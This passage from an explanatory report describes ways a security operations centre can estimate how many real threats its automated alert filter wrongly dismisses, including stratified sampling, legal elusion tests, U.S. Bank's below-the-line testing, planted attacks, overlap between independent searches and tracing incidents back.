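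Auditors can also overlook real threats, especially if they see the filter's "harmless" verdict. In Microsoft's phishing trial, seeing that verdict made analysts miss more of the planted errors. If auditors recognise only half of the misses they read, the SOC should double its estimate. Hiding the verdict helps, unless the logs lack the evidence. An audit also can't find attacks that never triggered an alert. In a multi-stage pipeline like Elastic's, the audit must cover alerts that fixed queries closed as well as those that agents closed.

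### Reading more of the risky dismissals

Analysts can get more from the same number of hours if they read more of the dismissals that the filter scored as risky. They then have to weight the results, since a miss in a heavily sampled group represents fewer unread misses:

estimated misses = sum over groups of (alerts in group × misses found / alerts read)

Suppose a SOC has 100,000 dismissed alerts and time to read 2,000. It splits the reading equally between the riskiest 10,000 and the rest:

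| Risk score | Dismissed alerts | Read | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Lowest 90% | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 50 misses. But by the rule of three, the low-risk group could contain up to 270 misses, so a SOC should report that upper limit with the estimate.

How much the method helps depends on how well the scores predict misses. If there are really 50 misses in the risky group and five in the other, a purely random sample of 2,000 would typically be off by about 52 misses. The split sample would typically be off by 31, and a random sample would have to be almost three times as large to match that. If the scores are useless and the 55 misses are spread evenly, the split sample would typically be off by 67, which is worse than the random one.

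Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, studied a model at Amazon that was wrong on 0.44% of 342,035 cases. With 500 labels, combining groups with sampling by score cut the average squared error to about a sixth of that from random sampling. Sampling by score alone cut it to about a quarter. On a small breast cancer dataset, where the scores were a poor guide to the model's mistakes, sampling by score alone did no better than random sampling.

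An error rate of 0.44% is still more than 80 times the share of missed threats among dismissed alerts in the 10,000-alert example. A sixfold gain would cut a 5,000-hour audit to about 830 hours, but few SOCs could spare that many hours either.

The method also helps to measure recall directly. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a search of a large collection for paragraphs about wages, which were rare. Taking 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range, instead of sampling at random, reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

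### Elusion tests in legal cases

Lawyers use the same kind of audit when one side in a lawsuit has to hand over its relevant documents. The documents that searches and reviewers don't select are called the "null set". In an elusion test, the side handing over documents reviews a random sample of the null set, as Sidley explains in its account of a patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan.

In that dispute, one company's null set contained 590,706 documents. According to the decision on FindLaw, the company sampled 2,397 of them and found two that it should have handed over. Scaled up, that is about 490 missed documents, though the sample is consistent with anything from about 60 to 1,800. To calculate recall, the court would also need to know how many relevant documents the company had already found.

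*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example. A search has found about 4,000 relevant documents and discarded about 100,000. Reviewers sample 1,078 of the discarded documents and find three that are relevant. The search therefore probably missed between 60 and 810 relevant documents, which puts its recall between 83% and 99%.

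The same sample would be far less informative in a SOC. If analysts read 1,078 dismissals in the 10,000-alert example and found three real threats, the filter could be missing anywhere from about 6 to 77 threats a day. It catches only 9.5 a day, so its recall could be anywhere from 11% to 63%. The range is this wide because the filter has caught only one real threat for every 1,000 alerts it dismissed, whereas the lawyers have found one relevant document for every 25 they discarded.

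ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the null set can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already marked relevant or irrelevant. For a SOC, this means rechecking some alerts that the filter escalated and an analyst then closed. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out real threats that analysts closed by mistake.

### Below-the-line testing at U.S. Bank

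Threshold testing, also called below-the-line testing, is a narrower audit that covers only activity just under a rule's cut-off. TD Bank neglected it for nearly all its rules, and U.S. Bank stopped doing it after getting alarming results.

From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring system could raise so that a small staff could handle them. The bank had only 30 investigators as late as 2012, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering. Investigators tested samples of transactions that fell just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested in the past year had led to a suspicious-activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the testing in April 2012.

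U.S. Bank's own tests regularly found that it should have reported more than 25%, and as much as 80%, of the tested transactions, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. U.S. Bancorp, the bank's parent company, agreed to pay a $528 million penalty, and the bank agreed to pay FinCEN another $70 million.

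A bank can't assume that the rate found in below-the-line testing holds for all the activity it left unread, because activity just below a cut-off should be more suspicious than activity far below it. When U.S. Bank later re-examined six months of activity, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about one for every 11 alerts. At the 50% rate, it would have filed about 12,000. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and one report can cover several alerts. Below-the-line testing is better for deciding whether to lower a threshold than for estimating recall.

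A below-the-line test also works only on alerts that the system can still produce. U.S. Bank had a rule that suppressed new alerts on any account that had raised one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating in just three of the bank's queries. Many of these could have been well above the threshold, where a below-the-line test does not sample.

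### Planted cases

A SOC can simulate attacks instead of searching for rare real ones. Security staff or a hired team carry out the simulations, such as a login with a stolen password, and record whether each one reaches an analyst. The precision of the resulting recall estimate depends on the number of simulated attacks, not on how rare real threats are. If the filter passes 57 of 60 to analysts, its estimated recall on such attacks is 95%, with a plausible range of about 86% to 99%. A random audit would need tens of thousands of alerts to be that precise.

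A SOC can simulate an attack on a real machine, which tests the whole chain, including whether any detector raises an alert. It can also place a ready-made alert in the triage agent's queue, but this tests only the agent and what comes after it.

The result holds only for threats like those planted. Suppose all 60 simulated attacks are noisy network scans, of which the filter catches 98%, but half of the real attacks are stolen-password logins, of which it catches 60%. Its overall recall is

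0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%

The test would report about 98%. A SOC can plant both kinds and weight the results by how common each is, but it can count only the attacks it has discovered. If the filter misses nearly all attacks of one kind, that kind will look rare and get little weight. A new technique that nobody has thought to simulate gets no weight.

Airports plant test threats during normal work. In the United States, software adds false images of weapons and other threats to X-rays of passengers' real bags and records whether the screener notices. This provides a steady supply of known threats, since real ones are extremely rare. It may also make screeners more alert, because threats appear more often.

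The results are useful only if someone collects them. GAO (2016) found that individual airports had not submitted complete results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. An earlier report, *Aviation Security*, noted that the Transportation Security Administration used the images only on passenger-screening machines, so they gave no information about checked baggage. It also warned that covert tests, in which investigators try to get forbidden objects past screeners, indicate performance but cannot by themselves measure any airport or screener comprehensively.

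### Overlap between two independent searches

A SOC can also estimate the total number of real attacks by comparing those the filter found with those found by a separate search, such as a threat hunt, in which analysts look through logs for intruders without waiting for an alert. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then checking how many in a second catch are already marked.

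Suppose the filter finds 40 real threats in a year, the hunt finds 20, and 16 of them are the same. The filter caught 16 of the hunters' 20, so its recall appears to be 80%. If 40 threats are 80% of the total, there were about 50:

estimated total = (found by filter × found by hunt) / found by both = (40 × 20) / 16 = 50

Together the two searches found 44 different threats, so about six remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 cases. The filter's recall could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which would put the total number of threats between 44 and about 71.

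The formula can be checked against the replayed attack in ALERT-BENCH, which produced 225 attack alerts. The simplest agent design caught 134 of them, AIDA caught 218, and they had 132 in common. The formula therefore estimates a total of 134 × 218 / 132, or about 221. This was an easy test because AIDA alone caught nearly every alert. In an ordinary hunt, the formula would have to estimate a far larger number of missed alerts.

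The method underestimates the number of attacks if the two searches have the same blind spots. Suppose another 25 attacks took place on laptops that sent no logs. Neither the filter nor the hunters could find them, so the formula would still give a total of 50 and a recall of 80%. The true total would be 75 and the true recall 53%. Correlated errors have a similar effect even when every attack is detectable. If attacks that are easy for one search to find tend to be easy for the other, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low.

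Hunters can make this worse by following up the filter's own alerts, which guarantees that they find many of the same threats. They can also cause the opposite error by deliberately avoiding areas that the filter covers well. If this reduces the overlap from 16 to 8, the estimated total doubles to 100. If they search only dismissed alerts, there is no overlap and the formula can't be used, although any threats they find are still confirmed misses.

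The hunters should therefore choose where to look without seeing the filter's results, and should use different data where possible. They will spend part of their time finding threats that the SOC has already caught, but the estimate can't be calculated without those duplicates.

### Tracing incidents back to dismissed alerts

A SOC learns of some missed attacks later, when a customer complains, the police call or stolen data appears for sale. It can then search its records for alerts from the same attack and find out what happened to them. Target discovered its ignored warnings this way after the Justice Department contacted it.

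A single case can reveal a fault but not a miss rate. For that, the SOC needs to trace every incident that it learned about from outside, including those that the filter had already escalated. Suppose there were ten in a year:

| What had happened to the alerts | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The filter escalated at least one | 5 |
| The filter dismissed them all | 2 |
| No detector raised an alert | 3 |

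The filter received alerts for seven of the attacks and passed on five, a recall of 71%. The detectors and filter together had a recall of 50%. If the SOC had traced only the incidents that surprised it, the first row would be empty and the filter's recall would appear to be zero.

With seven cases, the filter's recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The larger problem is that outsiders discover some kinds of attack much more often than others. Ransomware is obvious because it locks a company's files until the company pays, but an intruder who quietly copies designs may never be noticed. If the filter catches ransomware well but spies poorly, this method will overestimate its recall.

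An outcome can also have a cause other than a missed case. Schubert and colleagues caution that later heart events are an imperfect measure of missed heart disease, because some events have other causes and not every missed case leads to an event. An employee's password that turns up for sale may likewise have been stolen from another website, in which case the SOC would be wrong to count it as a missed intrusion.

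Tracing incidents takes little extra work, because a SOC has to investigate them anyway, but the results come late. If a filter began to miss more attacks in January, the increase might not show up in the incident reports until autumn, and by then the SOC may have changed the model.

### Measuring before and after a change

The easiest time to collect labels is before the filter starts closing alerts, because analysts still have to judge every one. Elastic's alert-analysis workflow for customers has automatic closing turned off by default. Elastic suggests starting with notes and tags and comparing the AI's results with the analysts' judgement. If analysts record their own verdict before they see the AI's, this comparison avoids much of the bias in the 92% figure. Measuring recall this way is still slow, because a SOC with 100 alerts a day, one in 1,000 of them real, would see about nine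 real threats in three months.

After the filter goes live, the SOC could keep sending a random 1% of dismissals to analysts. In the 10,000-alert example, analysts would spend two full shifts a day reviewing 95 alerts and find one miss about every 200 days. If a new model raised the miss rate from 5% to 20%, they would still find only one miss about every 50 days. Planted attacks would reveal the change much sooner, because the old model would miss about three of 60 and the new one about 12. The random sample would still be useful for finding threats that nobody thought to plant.

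Overall recall can also obscure the effect of a change. *STRAL* (Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues, 2026) tested an alert filter that updates itself with labels it requests while running. Half the requests are for alerts scoring close to the cut-off and half are for the highest-scoring alerts, so alerts that the filter confidently dismisses rarely get a label. On a stream containing 16,077 alerts marked as important, updating raised recall from 36.1% to 40.3%.

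The gain was modest because the updated filter caught about 3,000 important alerts that the original had missed but lost about 2,300 that the original had caught, or 40% of the original's detections. False positives rose by 151%. Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues also tried a version that checked each proposed update against alerts with known labels. On this stream, that version kept all the original filter's decisions, so it neither gained nor lost any detections, and it needed 3,550 labels instead of 2,000.

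Not all the important alerts in this dataset were confirmed attacks, and on two of the other three streams the updated filter kept every original detection. Still, a SOC that looked only at recall would have approved an update that dropped two in five of its earlier detections. The SOC can look for such losses by running the same planted attacks through both versions and listing those that only the old one catches.
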